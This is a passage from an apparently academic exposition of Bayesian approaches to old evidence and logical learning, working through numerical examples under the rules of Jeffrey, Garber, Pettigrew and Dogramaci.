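The credence in H rises if the discovery changes x and y so that this fraction increases. For the blurred view, the fraction was 1 while x and y were both 0.4, and it becomes 6/3 = 2 when x rises to 1. If the agent had discovered only that p makes q 90 per cent likely, the fraction would be 5.5/3 and her credence in p would end at 0.73. If B is 1, the old evidence was irrelevant to E and the discovery does not change the credence in H. If B is below 1, the evidence counted against E, and finding that H entails E lowers the credence in H.

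The formula also shows why H must make E *sufficiently* more probable. When E is practically certain, the fraction reduces to x/y. Suppose an agent thought E 60 per cent likely if H is true and 10 per cent likely if it is false, and a calculation corrects these figures to 90 and 20. H still makes E more probable, and E is now more probable given H than it was, but x/y has fallen from 6 to 4.5, so the agent should become less confident in H.

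### When the order does not matter

If the agent moves her credence only after the blurred view, she gets a different answer. By then her credences are 0.48 in "p and q", 0.12 in "p and not-q", 0.32 in "not-p and q" and 0.08 in "neither". Moving the 0.12 to "p and q" leaves p at 0.6, so she has to go back and revise the credences she had before the blurred view.

However, she can instead record the correction as a set of multipliers. Moving the 0.36 in her earlier credences multiplied "p and q" by 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, multiplied "p and not-q" by 0, and left the other two entries alone. If she applies those multipliers to her credences after the blurred view, she gets 1.20, 0, 0.32 and 0.08. Dividing by the total puts p at 0.75, as before. The two steps commute when each consists of multiplying the entries by fixed factors and rescaling, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

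Updates generally do not commute when each one fixes the credence that a statement must end up with. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) makes the corresponding point about Jeffrey conditionalization, a point that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had established in 1982. If one observation sets the credence in a statement to 0.9 and a later one sets it to 0.7, the credence ends at 0.7, but in the reverse order it ends at 0.9. Updating by likelihoods gives the same result in either order because it multiplies credences by factors.

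Wagner's phrase "quite apart from this" adds the further condition that the evidence for E has to be separate from the news that H explains it. If the agent's credence in q had reached 0.8 partly because she suspected that p entailed q, reapplying the full factor of 6 would count her suspicion twice.

### Why the discovery alone should leave the theory where it was

The rule's most contestable assumption is in step 2, which holds the credence in H fixed while the agent ignores the evidence. One defense is that, before anyone has looked at the instrument, the agent who learns that p entails q learns what the theory commits her to, but not whether that commitment is true. A critic can reply that she had a credence of 0.6 that q was false, and has now learned that if q is false, so is p. The critic can then ask why her credence in q should rise from 0.4 to 0.76 when her credence in p could have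 fallen instead.

The answer depends on where the 0.4 came from. Suppose her credence in q were 0.01 because the instrument had given that reading in about one of every hundred past trials. If she moved her credence at this stage, she would keep her 0.6 in p and raise her credence in q to just over 0.6, despite the record. She should go back further, to a time before she knew the record. If her credence in q was 0.5 then, the record has a Bayes factor of 1/99 for q. Moving credence at that earlier stage gives 0.60, 0, 0.20 and 0.20. Applying the record then lowers her credence in p to about 0.03, which is the right result for a theory that predicts something she has excellent reason not to expect.

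So the assumption that the credence in H stays the same is plausible only for credences that do not yet reflect any evidence about E, favourable or unfavourable. This affects the common example too. If weak evidence against q had lowered the credence in q from 0.5 to 0.4, the discovery would lower the credence in p from 0.6 to 0.55, and a clear reading of the instrument would raise it to 0.75 instead of 0.79.

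Even then, some discoveries bear on a theory directly. In Jeffrey's acupuncture case, the discovery should lower credence in the theory, but reparation would raise it. The rule therefore applies only when the discovery affects H solely through E.

Garber's rule gives the same result as reparation when the agent considers the implication sentence "p ⊢ q" equally likely whether p is true or false. Her credence in it might be 0.2, made up of 0.12 on "p and q", 0.032 on "not-p and q" and 0.048 on "neither". Conditionalizing on it gives her 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24, the same credences as moving the 0.36. A Garberian could therefore say that reparation is a special case of conditionalization, for agents who see no connection between a theory's truth and its having this consequence.

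Wagner denies that this works in general. For a hypothesis that bears on a countable, possibly infinite, family of pieces of evidence, he concludes that no approach of Garber's type can reproduce the results of his generalized rule. The difficulty can arise when there are infinitely many possible results. When an agent conditionalizes on a sentence L, no credence can grow by a factor of more than 1/P(L). In the common example the largest factor is 2.5, so the Garberian agent's credence in "p ⊢ q" can be anything up to 0.4. Now suppose a measurement has infinitely many possible results. The agent's credence in result n, given H, was 2/3ⁿ, and a calculation shows that it should be 1/2ⁿ. Her credence in "H and result n" then grows by a factor of (3/2)ⁿ/2, which has no upper limit, so conditionalizing on a sentence with a credence above 0 cannot produce this change. Actual measurements have finitely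 many distinguishable results, so the objection matters more for whether the two rules are the same in principle than for any case a scientist is likely to meet.

### Credences that nobody held

Reparation requires credences from before the agent knew E. No physicist had a credence in general relativity before astronomers discovered the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because the theory did not yet exist. Eells raised the same difficulty for the counterfactual reply to Glymour.

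She can't recover her earlier credences from her present ones. Suppose a second agent's earlier credences in the four combinations were 0.54, 0.06, 0.36 and 0.04. After observing q, she has credence 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p, like the agent in the common example. But when she discovers that p entails q and goes back to her earlier credences, she has only 0.06 to move, so her credence in p rises to 0.60/0.96, or 0.625, instead of 0.79. Brian Skyrms discusses this loss of information in the essay after Jeffrey's in a 1983 volume. Conditionalizing on a statement erases the relative credences of everything the statement rules out, so an agent cannot undo it later unless she has kept a record. One remedy Skyrms considers is to store the old credences alongside the new ones at every update.

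Still, the rule needs less than a full record. When E is certain, the final credence in H depends only on the credence in H apart from E and on how likely E would be if H were false. A physicist in 1915 could have had reasonable opinions about both, even if she had always known about Mercury's motion. She could ask how plausible general relativity was on other grounds, and how well its rivals accounted for the anomaly. Reparation is therefore close to Howson's approach, which also evaluates the evidence as though it were not yet certain.

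The blog *Bayesian Spectacles* gives a similar reason for ignoring the historical order. In its example, Einstein publishes first, astronomers collect their data five years later, and nobody at first thinks the data relevant. In both this history and the real one, scientists have a theory and some data and wrongly judge the data equally probable whether or not the theory is true. The discovery that the data are relevant corrects this judgment, regardless of when the data arrived.

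A more radical response drops the agent's history altogether. Climenhaga holds that the probability of A given B is the mind-independent degree to which B supports A, and argues that this interpretation better models good reasoning in some cases of old evidence. It explains how Mercury's motion can support a theory even if everyone who had considered the theory already knew about the motion. But on this view, general relativity presumably supported that motion just as strongly before Einstein did the calculation. We would still need a rule for a person who does not yet know how strong the support is, which reparation is meant to provide.

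### Hypotheses that the evidence suggested

Sometimes a scientist frames a hypothesis H to account for a known truth E. The crudest way to do this, described in Jeffrey's 1983 paper, is to let H be "E and G", where G is a favourite idea. Reparation handles this case correctly. The agent always knew that H entails E, so her earlier credence in "H and not-E" was 0 and she has no credence to move. If she considered E and G independent, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6, then her earlier credence in H was 0.24. Learning E raises it to 0.6, which is her unchanged credence in G.

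Most cases are less clear. A scientist who knows E and thinks up H because of it may be 0.6 confident in H, and part of that confidence already comes from E. If she uses 0.6 as her earlier credence and applies the rule, she will count E twice and reach 0.79. She needs her credence in H based on everything except E. That number is hard to estimate when E led her to H, and Jeffrey's rule gives her no way to find it.

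She may also overestimate how probable H makes E. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns that fitting a theory to old evidence can lead people to make this mistake. Suppose that p implies q only after the scientist has tuned an adjustable constant, and that p makes q only 50 per cent likely across the values the constant could reasonably have taken. Wagner's extension then multiplies her odds on p by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which raises her credence in p from 0.6 to 0.65.

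## Eliminating impossible worlds: Hacking's proposal and Pettigrew's update rule

In the common example, Jeffrey's rule moves the agent's 0.36 credence in "p and not-q" to "p and q". Pettigrew's rule, which builds on an idea of Ian Hacking's, instead eliminates "p and not-q" and scales up her remaining credences, just as someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number eliminates the three odd outcomes and scales up the rest. On this account, proofs and observations both work by removing possibilities that the agent had not yet ruled out.

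### Personal possibility

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a paper first published in 1967, imagines a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The argument for complying is that a person whose credences break the axioms will lose money whatever happens. This argument depends on which worlds "whatever happens" covers. If it covers only logically possible worlds, the digit is the same in all of them, and spreading credence over ten digits invites a sure loss. If it also covers worlds in which the digit is any of the other nine, credence 1/10 in each digit carries no such risk.

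If being rational means doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective, the worlds that count in judging a choice are those that this perspective leaves open. Pettigrew starts with the narrowest alternative, that only the actual world counts. Anyone whose choice turned out worse than another would then be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. Counting every world that could really have been the case is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there could not have been one without the other, but someone who has never heard this is not irrational to bet as if they were two people. Similarly, a person may not have reasoned long enough to rule out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes, so that world counts too.

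Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Hacking counted something as *personally possible* for an agent when she does not know that it is false. Pettigrew prefers not to rely on knowledge, since some philosophers doubt that we need the notion of knowledge in addition to credences. He counts a world as personally possible for an agent if her experience, reasoning or other mental activity has not yet ruled it out.

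In the common example, all four combinations of truth values for p and q are personally possible for the agent before she discovers that p entails q, and no set of bets she would accept at her credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q loses money in all four. Afterwards only three combinations remain, and the pair of bets from the first section, which she would accept, loses money in each.

Philosophers also defend the probability axioms by appeal to accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the truth values, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. We can compare the agent's credences with credences of 0.5 in both statements:

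| | inaccuracy of 0.6 in p, 0.4 in q | inaccuracy of 0.5 in each |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| p and not-q | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| not-p and q | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Her credences might be more accurate than the alternative pair while "p and not-q" is still open, but once she has ruled it out, the alternative is more accurate at every remaining world.

De Finetti proved that an agent avoids a sure loss on bets exactly when we can give the worlds in question non-negative weights, adding up to 1, so that her credence in each statement equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Predd and colleagues proved that she avoids this kind of guaranteed inaccuracy under exactly the same condition. The condition amounts to probabilism if the worlds are the logically possible ones, and to a weaker norm, which Pettigrew calls *Personal Probabilism*, if they are the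 personally possible ones.

The more an agent has worked out, the more the norm constrains her credences. In the earlier case of noticing, a person had credences in three sentences, A, B and C, without realising that C was the sentence "A or B". At first she has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of assigning truth and falsehood to the three sentences, and any credences are permissible. When she realises what C is, she eliminates the three worlds in which A or B is true and C is false, and the one in which only C is true. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, she eliminates a fifth world, and her credence in C must equal the sum.

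Personal possibility also accounts for the student who becomes more certain of Peirce's law with each row of her truth table. Let F be the formula, and suppose she starts by giving credence 1/8 to each of the eight ways in which A, B and F could be true or false, so that her credence in F is 1/2. Completing the first row eliminates the world where A and B are true and F is false. F is true in four of the seven remaining worlds, so her credence in it rises to 4/7. The next three rows raise it to 4/6, 4/5 and finally 1. Garber's system, by contrast, requires her to be certain of F before she begins.

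### Learning a statement and losing worlds directly

In the simplest kind of learning, an agent becomes certain of a statement in which she already had a credence. This may happen when the logic tutor vouches for Peirce's law to a student, or when an agent sees a proof of an implication sentence "H ⊢ E" that she had been considering. The agent should then conditionalize on the statement, as Garber proposed.

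Pettigrew adds a second kind of learning, in which the agent rules out worlds directly, although no statement she has a credence in is true at exactly the worlds that remain. The person who notices that C is "A or B" learns in this way. She has credences in A, B and C, and none of these is true at exactly the four worlds that remain.

He argues that a theory of logical learning needs both kinds. Consider first an agent who has credences only in a theory H and some evidence E. If E is old evidence, as the motion of Mercury was for Einstein, she is already certain of E and gives no credence to the world where H is true and E is false. Deleting that world when she discovers that H entails E therefore leaves her credence in H unchanged. The deletion also represents less than she has discovered, because the claim that H entails E is stronger than the claim that H is not in fact true without E.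 To let the discovery change her credence in H, we have to give her a credence in "H ⊢ E" itself, so that H entails E in some of the worlds where H and E are both true but not in others.

But an implication sentence does not help an agent who does not know what it means. Suppose an agent has credences in H, E and "H ⊢ E" but has not yet understood how the third relates to the other two. To learn this, she must rule out only the world where H and "H ⊢ E" are true and E is false. None of her three statements is false at only that world. We could add one that is, "it is not the case that H and 'H ⊢ E' are true and E is false", but this would also add worlds, including some where the new statement's truth value does not match its meaning. She would have to rule those out before she could learn anything from the statement, and the same difficulty would arise again. Pettigrew concludes that at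 some point an agent must be able to rule out worlds without learning that a statement is true.

Garber imposed his modus ponens condition as an external constraint on the agent's credences, to tie the turnstile to implication. On the present account, an agent who satisfies this condition has ruled out certain worlds by coming to understand the turnstile.

### Conditionalizing and superconditioning

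Pettigrew's update rules apply to plans. Suppose an agent is about to do some reasoning or make an observation. The possible results, E₁ to Eₖ, divide her personally possible worlds into non-overlapping groups. Her plan assigns to each result Eᵢ the credences Pᵢ she will adopt if she learns it.

If some statement Xᵢ is true at exactly the worlds in Eᵢ, and her credence in it is above 0, the plan should be

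Pᵢ(Y) = P(Y | Xᵢ) for every statement Y.

When there is no such statement, her plan should be a *superconditioning* plan. This means that there are weights for her personally possible worlds, none negative and all adding up to 1, such that for every statement Y

- P(Y) = the total weight of the worlds where Y is true;
- Pᵢ(Y) = the total weight of the worlds in Eᵢ where Y is true, divided by the total weight of the worlds in Eᵢ, provided that this last total is above 0.

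She does not need to have a credence in any single world. It is enough that some assignment of weights fits both her present credences and all her planned ones, though more than one assignment may fit.

In Pettigrew's example, a person knows that the third of her sentences is "A or B". She has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and she is drawing a truth table that will show her whether A and B are both true. These weights fit her credences:

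| world | weight |
|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 |
| only A true | 1/12 |
| only B true | 6/12 |
| neither true | 3/12 |

For instance, the worlds where A is true have a total weight of 3/12, which matches her credence of 1/4 in A. If the table shows that A and B are both true, only the first world is left, and she should have credence 1 in all three sentences. If it shows that they are not both true, she drops the first world and divides the other weights by 10/12. Her credences should then be 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Her credence in "A or B" used to be lower than the sum of her credences in A and B. It now equals that sum, as it must when two statements exclude each other.

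Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that we can represent such a plan as conditionalization on some richer set of possibilities exactly when the agent's prior credences are a weighted average of the credences the plan allows afterwards. Pettigrew's rule also requires the credences planned for a result to fit the worlds that result leaves open. The plan in the example passes Huttegger's test, because the agent gives weight 1/6 to learning that A and B are both true and 5/6 to learning that they are not both true, and 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, her present credence in A. An agent who plans to be more confident in A however the calculation turns out would fail, since an average cannot lie below all the numbers it averages. Huttegger takes a change that we cannot represent in this way as a sign that the agent has not responded to anything she learned.

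### What a departure from the rule costs

Pettigrew proves two theorems about agents who do not follow a superconditioning plan. First, such an agent will accept bets before and after learning the result, at prices her credences make fair, that together lose her money at every personally possible world. Second, some other pair of prior credences and plan has lower combined inaccuracy, before and after learning, at every one of those worlds. The second theorem covers every measure of inaccuracy that adds up a score for each statement, changes smoothly with the credence, and on which an agent expects her own credence to score best. The converses also hold, so an agent who follows a superconditioning plan avoids both the sure loss and the guaranteed extra inaccuracy.

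Both proofs use the same construction. Write the agent's present credences and all her planned ones in one long row. Then make a row for each world w. If w belongs to Eᵢ, replace her present credences and the credences Pᵢ with the truth values at w, and leave the other planned credences as they are. If her original row is a weighted average of the rows for worlds, then the part of it that contains Pᵢ satisfies

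Pᵢ = (weighted truth values at the worlds in Eᵢ) + (1 − m) × Pᵢ,

where m is the total weight of those worlds. Subtracting (1 − m) × Pᵢ from both sides and dividing by m gives the superconditioning formula. If her row is not such an average, one can draw a flat boundary that has her row on one side and all the rows for worlds on the other. The coefficients of this boundary tell a bookmaker what stakes to offer. With squared distances, the nearest weighted average to her row is the pair of credences and plan that beats hers in accuracy.

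To calculate the loss, suppose that the agent in the common example is about to learn whether "p and not-q" is true, and that she plans to move her 0.36 credence in it to "p and q" if it is false. Conditionalization would raise her credence in "p and q" from 0.24 to 0.375, but she plans to raise it to 0.60. A bookmaker buys from her, for $24, a bet that returns $100 if "p and q" is true. He also sells her, for $30.40, a bet that returns $47.50 if "p and not-q" is false. Both prices are fair by her credences. If she learns that "p and not-q" is false, he sells her a $100 bet on "p and q" for $60, which is now her fair price. The two $100 bets cancel, and she has lost $18.90. If she learns that "p and not-q" is true, he makes no further bet, and she has lost $6.40.

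This does not refute Jeffrey's rule, which has her move her credence in just this way before she takes account of the evidence. The agent in Jeffrey's cases discovers whether p *entails* q, and if she discovers that it does not, all four combinations stay open. Her two possible discoveries therefore do not partition the four worlds, and to apply the theorem we need worlds that also settle whether p entails q. Moving the 0.36 can then be part of a superconditioning plan. If her credence in the entailment is 0.2, for instance, she can plan to end with 0.6 in p and 0.76 in q if it holds, as long as she plans to lower her credence in q to 0.31 if it fails, so that the weighted average is her present 0.4. The theorems thus rule out a way of updating only relative to a set of worlds, and much of the disagreement between the rules concerns which worlds to use.

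Two familiar arguments for conditionalization do not carry over to updating by eliminating worlds directly. In 1976 Peter Brown showed that an agent who plans to conditionalize expects to make the best decisions afterwards, and in 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that she expects to have the most accurate credences. Both arguments use her present credences to calculate an expected value over worlds. As Pettigrew points out, someone with credences only in A, B and C does not have credences in the eight individual worlds, so she cannot calculate these expected values. Pettigrew's own sure-loss and accuracy arguments compare outcomes one world at a time, so they do not need expected values.

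### Learning "if p then q" cannot help p

An agent who learns only "if p then q" deletes "p and not-q". In the common example, this lowers her credence in the theory p from 0.6 to 0.375 and raises her credence in the prediction q from 0.4 to 0.625, as shown in the comparison with Jeffrey's rule.

The direction of these changes does not depend on the numbers. Call her credences a in "p and q", b in "p and not-q", c in "not-p and q" and d in "neither", and suppose that b is below 1. Deleting b changes her credence in p from a + b to a/(1 − b). Since a + b + c + d = 1,

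(a + b) − a/(1 − b) = b(1 − a − b)/(1 − b) = b(c + d)/(1 − b).

This is never negative, so her credence in p never rises. It stays the same only if b is 0 or she was already certain of p. Her credence in q changes from a + c to (a + c)/(1 − b), which is never lower.

Learning "if p then q" by deletion therefore cannot raise anyone's credence in p, whatever p and q are about. This is partly reasonable, because a hypothesis should lose credence when it turns out to imply something improbable. The agent has learned of a new way her theory could be wrong, and she had been 60 per cent confident that q was false. But the result also means that deletion over these four worlds can never represent what happened in 1915, even when the evidence is still uncertain. Under this rule, a scientist who derives a prediction becomes less confident in her theory, and if the prediction then comes true, she ends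 up only as confident as if she had learned the outcome without the derivation.

To avoid this, an agent needs a credence in the implication. She may then gain or lose confidence in p, depending on how she divided that credence. Elimination is compatible with Garber's rule here, since conditionalizing on "p ⊢ q" also eliminates worlds.

### Whether the norms demand anything

Dogramaci doubts that norms of this kind require anything of anyone. He argues against Robbie Williams's view, which resembles Pettigrew's but takes the relevant worlds to be those that might, in the person's own view, be actual. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that it will rain tomorrow, 1/2 that it will snow, and 3/4 that it will do one or the other. If rain and snow excluded each other, her credence in "rain or snow" ought to be 1. But we can always describe her as thinking that it might both rain and snow, and then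 her credences are coherent. A student who accepts every step of a proof but doubts the conclusion escapes criticism in the same way, because in his view the conclusion might be false. Dogramaci holds that it is never correct to call someone irrational when we could avoid doing so just by adding one more possibility to those she entertains. He admits that he has no argument for this premise but finds it highly plausible.

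Pettigrew replies that the charge rests on confusing two claims. Even if, for every statement, there could be someone who is not required to be certain of it, it does not follow that nobody is required to be certain of anything. The charge depends on that second claim. He has derived the formula (p → q) → (not-q → not-p) in several proof systems and checked it by truth tables, so he has ruled out every world where it is false and must have credence 1 in it. He could still break this requirement, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes. The first normally determines the second, but it could fail to do so and leave him with a credence of 0.5.

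The reply works only if something other than a person's credences determines which worlds she has ruled out. Otherwise the credence of 0.5 would show that she had not ruled the worlds out. Pettigrew suggests, without committing himself, that a person has ruled out a world if one of her reasoning or perceptual processes is reliable and has produced a set of worlds that excludes it. A process is reliable if the sets it produces tend to contain the actual world. Something like this account has to be true if Personal Probabilism is to have any content.

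An opposite worry is that the norm is still too demanding. Suppose q is derived from p through a lemma r. On Monday the agent proves that p entails r, which removes every world where p is true and r false. On Tuesday she proves that r entails q, which removes every world where r is true and q false. Since r is either true or false in any world where p is true and q false, the two proofs together remove all such worlds. Personal Probabilism now requires her credence in q to be at least as high as her credence in p, even if she has not put the two results together. Pettigrew considers a general objection of this kind, that a statement might be true at all of an agent's personally possible worlds without her realising it. He answers that she cannot rule out every world where the statement is false without realising that she has.

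This is easy to believe for one lemma but not for a hard puzzle. If each clue removes the worlds where it is false, a solver who has understood the last clue has only the solution left and must be certain of it at once, so Watson would not need to look at the note.

Hacking had avoided this difficulty. He applied personal possibility to statements and placed no requirements on how judgements about different statements fit together. His agent may therefore know that "p and not-r" and "r and not-q" are both false without knowing that "p and not-q" is false. Skipper and Bjerring quote his reason, that such requirements "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". They object that his agent then shows no logical competence at all, because she does not have to make even the simplest inferences.

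One reply to them is that an agent may have a duty to reason even though she has no duty to know the result in advance. According to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, someone who will conditionalize on free information always expects her later decisions to be at least as good if she gets it, and to be better if it might change her mind. Reasoning takes effort, so she ought to do it when the expected gain outweighs the effort. Suppose someone offers the person with the truth table a bet on A that costs $30 and returns $100. At her credence of 1/4 she would refuse it. If she finishes the table first, she has a 1/6 chance of finding A and B both true and making $70 on the bet. Otherwise her credence in A will be 1/10 and she will still refuse. Finishing the table is therefore worth about $11.67 to her, and she is open to criticism if she doesn't finish it when the effort would matter less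 to her than that sum.

This explains why we blame people for missing easy inferences but not hard ones, and why a logic teacher has less excuse than a first-year student. It also agrees with Hacking's judgement that computing the digit of pi would be a waste if the prize were small. Pettigrew concludes further that an ideal agent, who could reason without using any resources, ought to know every logical truth. Such an agent would not have to know every fact, because observation might still use resources.

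### How reasoning removes a world

The update rule applies only after an agent has ruled out some worlds. Pettigrew acknowledges that he leaves open how she does so, and he compares this with the usual Bayesian practice of taking observations as given. The gap matters more for logic, since working out which worlds to remove is most of the task. His assumption that learning only removes worlds also makes every mistake permanent. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. A listener convinced by it would have removed every world where the theorem is false, and later news of the error could not restore those worlds.

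Skipper and Bjerring model the reasoning itself. They represent an agent's resources by n, the number of inference steps she can take using a fixed list of rules. If the only rule lets her infer A from "A and B", she needs one step to get A from "A and B" and two steps to get it from "(A and B) and (A and B)". Her worlds include logically impossible ones, which can be any incomplete or inconsistent collections of sentences. When she reasons, she replaces each impossible world with an *expansion* of it, which contains everything in the original and adds only sentences she can derive from it within n steps. Each expansion keeps the weight of the world it replaces.

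They prove that if B follows from A within n steps, then an agent with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B by some course of reasoning of that length. She can likewise become certain of any logical truth that she can prove within n steps. She need not do this reasoning, since she can always choose to take no steps. The model therefore describes what she can infer but not what she should infer, though Good's theorem could supply an account of the latter.

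Pettigrew suggests that he might adopt their account to explain how an agent learns a logical truth, and keep his own account of how she should update on it. In the common example, however, their model does not have the effect that his rule needs. Suppose the agent can derive q from p within n steps. The impossible world that contains p and not-q then expands into one that contains p, not-q and q, and keeps its weight of 0.36. Her credence in p stays at 0.6 and her credence in q rises to 0.76, just as when she moves the 0.36 under Jeffrey's rule. But her credence in not-q is still 0.6, so her credences in q and not-q add up to 1.36. Because expansions only add sentences to worlds, reasoning in this model can never lower a credence.

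One way to join the two accounts is to add a step that neither contains, in which the agent deletes a world once it includes both a sentence and its negation. In the common example, this brings her credences to 0.375 in p and 0.625 in q, as Pettigrew's rule requires. With this step, she has ruled out a world when she has derived a contradiction from it.

The combination also helps with the lemma, but it has a drawback. Consider an impossible world that contains p and not-q and is silent about r. An agent who can take only one step cannot derive a contradiction from it, so it stays open for her, in the same way that she could understand every clue of a puzzle without yet knowing the answer. If the world had to contain either r or not-r, she could find a contradiction in one step either way. So the worlds must be allowed to leave some questions unsettled. But then her credences in r and not-r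 may be 0.3 and 0.5, with the remaining 0.2 on worlds that contain neither. At those credences she would sell a pair of bets for $80, even though she can easily see that one of them will cost her $100.

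## Rules of reasoning in place of conditionalization: Dogramaci's view

A chess player who calculates three moves further ahead gets no new information about the position, but she may go from expecting White to win to expecting a draw. The statistician I. J. Good called a probability that changes through thought alone an *evolving* probability, and later a *dynamic* one. The idea needs a rule for which changes are reasonable. Good's suggestion for implications, which Garber rejected, did not settle whether the credence in the hypothesis should rise or fall.

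In his two 2018 papers, Dogramaci treats a proof as part of a course of reasoning and looks for the rules that such reasoning should follow. Garber and Pettigrew instead treat a proof as something an agent updates on, much as she would on an observation.

### Having support for a credence and holding it rationally

Suppose someone reads a good study which finds that coffee is healthy, but ignores it and is confident that coffee is healthy only because she loves coffee. The study supports her credence, but she does not hold it rationally. Epistemologists have long distinguished between having support for a belief and holding it rationally, and Dogramaci complains that Bayesians never draw this distinction for credences. Bayesians offer probabilism as a condition on rationally held credences, which is implausible because nobody has reasoned her way to every logical truth.

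Dogramaci is willing to accept that a creature who followed the correct rules of reasoning relentlessly and without error would end up with credences that obey the probability axioms. In that sense every rational thinker has support for such credences, though she need not have the credences themselves. The same is true of beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may have support for believing Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, but she can rationally come to believe it only by reasoning from the axioms in small steps or by trusting someone who has.

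Dogramaci's central thesis is that a credence is rational if and only if, and because, any reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules. These rules give permissions, which strong enough opposing reasons can cancel. For instance, someone who believes p and "if p then q" may infer q, unless she has good reason to think that q is false.

Dogramaci denies that conditionalization bears on how logic constrains credences, but he does not argue against it as a rule for empirical evidence. He cites Staffel's point that people often reason with credences without taking account of any new evidence.

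### Four norms and two conditions

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci proposes these norms for a person who is considering the statements in question:

- If she has evidence that lets her know p, she must adopt credence 1 in p on the basis of that evidence.
- If she can know that p and q are not both true, she must revise her credences so that her credence in "p or q" is the sum of her credences in p and in q.
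- If she can know that p is not true without q, and her credence in q is lower than her credence in p, she must raise the one or lower the other until q is at least as high as p.
- If she can know that exactly one of several statements is true, she must revise her credences in them so that they add up to 1.

The agent must make each change on the basis of what she can know, so arriving at suitable numbers by luck is not enough. The norms overlap, and the last can be derived mathematically from the others. Dogramaci thinks this is no objection, because mathematicians choose axioms for economy and people do not reason from axioms. For example, a detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder directly makes her credences in the two possibilities add up to 1.

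"Can know" is short for "is in a position to know". Dogramaci takes this notion from other work in epistemology, where it has no agreed definition. He assumes that a person can know what follows by a simple step from what she already knows, but cannot know a remote consequence, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, without a proof. He doesn't make his norms depend on what she actually knows, because then she could escape a norm by refusing to believe the obvious.

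The norms also apply only if she is, or ought to be, interested in the statements. This condition comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who observed in 1986 that a sensible person avoids cluttering her mind with pointless conclusions. Anyone who believes that birds fly could infer "birds fly or the moon is cheese", but would gain nothing by it. When she is interested in a question, or ought to be, she is required, and not just permitted, to draw the conclusion.

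Dogramaci uses the condition against an argument by David Christensen. In Christensen's example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she is plainly irrational because she does not conclude that she is in danger. Christensen thinks that removing every mistake of this sort leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience. Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, whereas most people have no such reason to care about Fermat's theorem.

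An agent can meet one of the two conditions without the other. A person who has staked money on the trillionth digit of pi ought to be interested in it, but she is not in a position to know it until somebody calculates it, so she can rationally keep her credence of 1/10.

### Conjunctions and conditional credence

*Rational Credence Through Reasoning* adds a rule for statements joined by "and". If a person has rational credence x in p and rational credence y in q conditional on p, she may adopt credence xy in "p and q". Dogramaci thinks people already reason this way when they think in frequencies. If half the cars on a road are red and one in six of the red cars is a BMW, then one car in twelve is a red BMW. If a quarter of the cars are BMWs and a third of those are red, the answer is again one in twelve. Bayes's theorem follows because the two calculations must agree, so he thinks a reasoner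 justifies the theorem using the simpler rule.

The standard theory defines conditional credence as a ratio of two ordinary credences. Dogramaci takes it to be an attitude in its own right, related to ordinary credences by the conjunction rule. A person can therefore reason from a conditional credence to a credence in the conjunction. Under the ratio definition, she would need the credence in the conjunction before she could have the conditional credence.

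The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active philosophy student. Most people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Applying the conjunction rule corrects this mistake. If the credence that she is a bank teller is 0.05, and the credence that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller is 0.8, the credence in both should be 0.04. Dogramaci allows that people's initial credences in the two statements may both be rational until they consider the statements together, as they must when asked to rank them. He thinks it is irrational to keep both credences after that.

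### The common example

The agent has credence 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q, and discovers that p entails q. She can now know that p is not true without q, so the third norm applies. Any final credences satisfy it if her credence in p is no higher than her credence in q. She could raise q to 0.6, lower p to 0.4, or move both to 0.5. She could also adopt the credences in p and q from Jeffrey's first step (0.6 and 0.76), Pettigrew's deletion (0.375 and 0.625), or Garber (0.75 and 0.9).

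The pairs with equal credences are rather drastic changes, although they look like the most modest ones. Once she has ruled out "p and not-q", the difference between her credences in q and in p is her credence in "not-p and q". If the two credences are equal, she is certain that the instrument will not give the predicted reading unless the theory is true. Yet she had credence 0.16 that the theory was false and the instrument would give that reading, and she has learned nothing against this possibility. At credences of 0.5 in each, she would regard as worthless a bet that pays $100 if q is true and p is false. None of Dogramaci's norms forbids this. He says he would like to have principles on when a person may *not* adopt a credence, but that they are hard to find.

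The conjunction rule gives her something better to do. She now has to expect q with certainty on the supposition that p, and not-p with certainty on the supposition that not-q. She can reason from either end:

| | p and q | not-p and q | neither | total for p | total for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning from p | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| reasoning from not-q | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

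In the upper row she keeps her 0.6 in p and multiplies it by her new conditional credence of 1 in q given p. She also keeps her credence of 0.4 in q given not-p, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "not-p and q". In the lower row she keeps her 0.6 in not-q, all of which now goes to "neither", and splits the remaining 0.4 in the old proportions. Both calculations follow the rule, and they give the two results that the first section reached by moving the 0.36 to "p and q" or to "neither".

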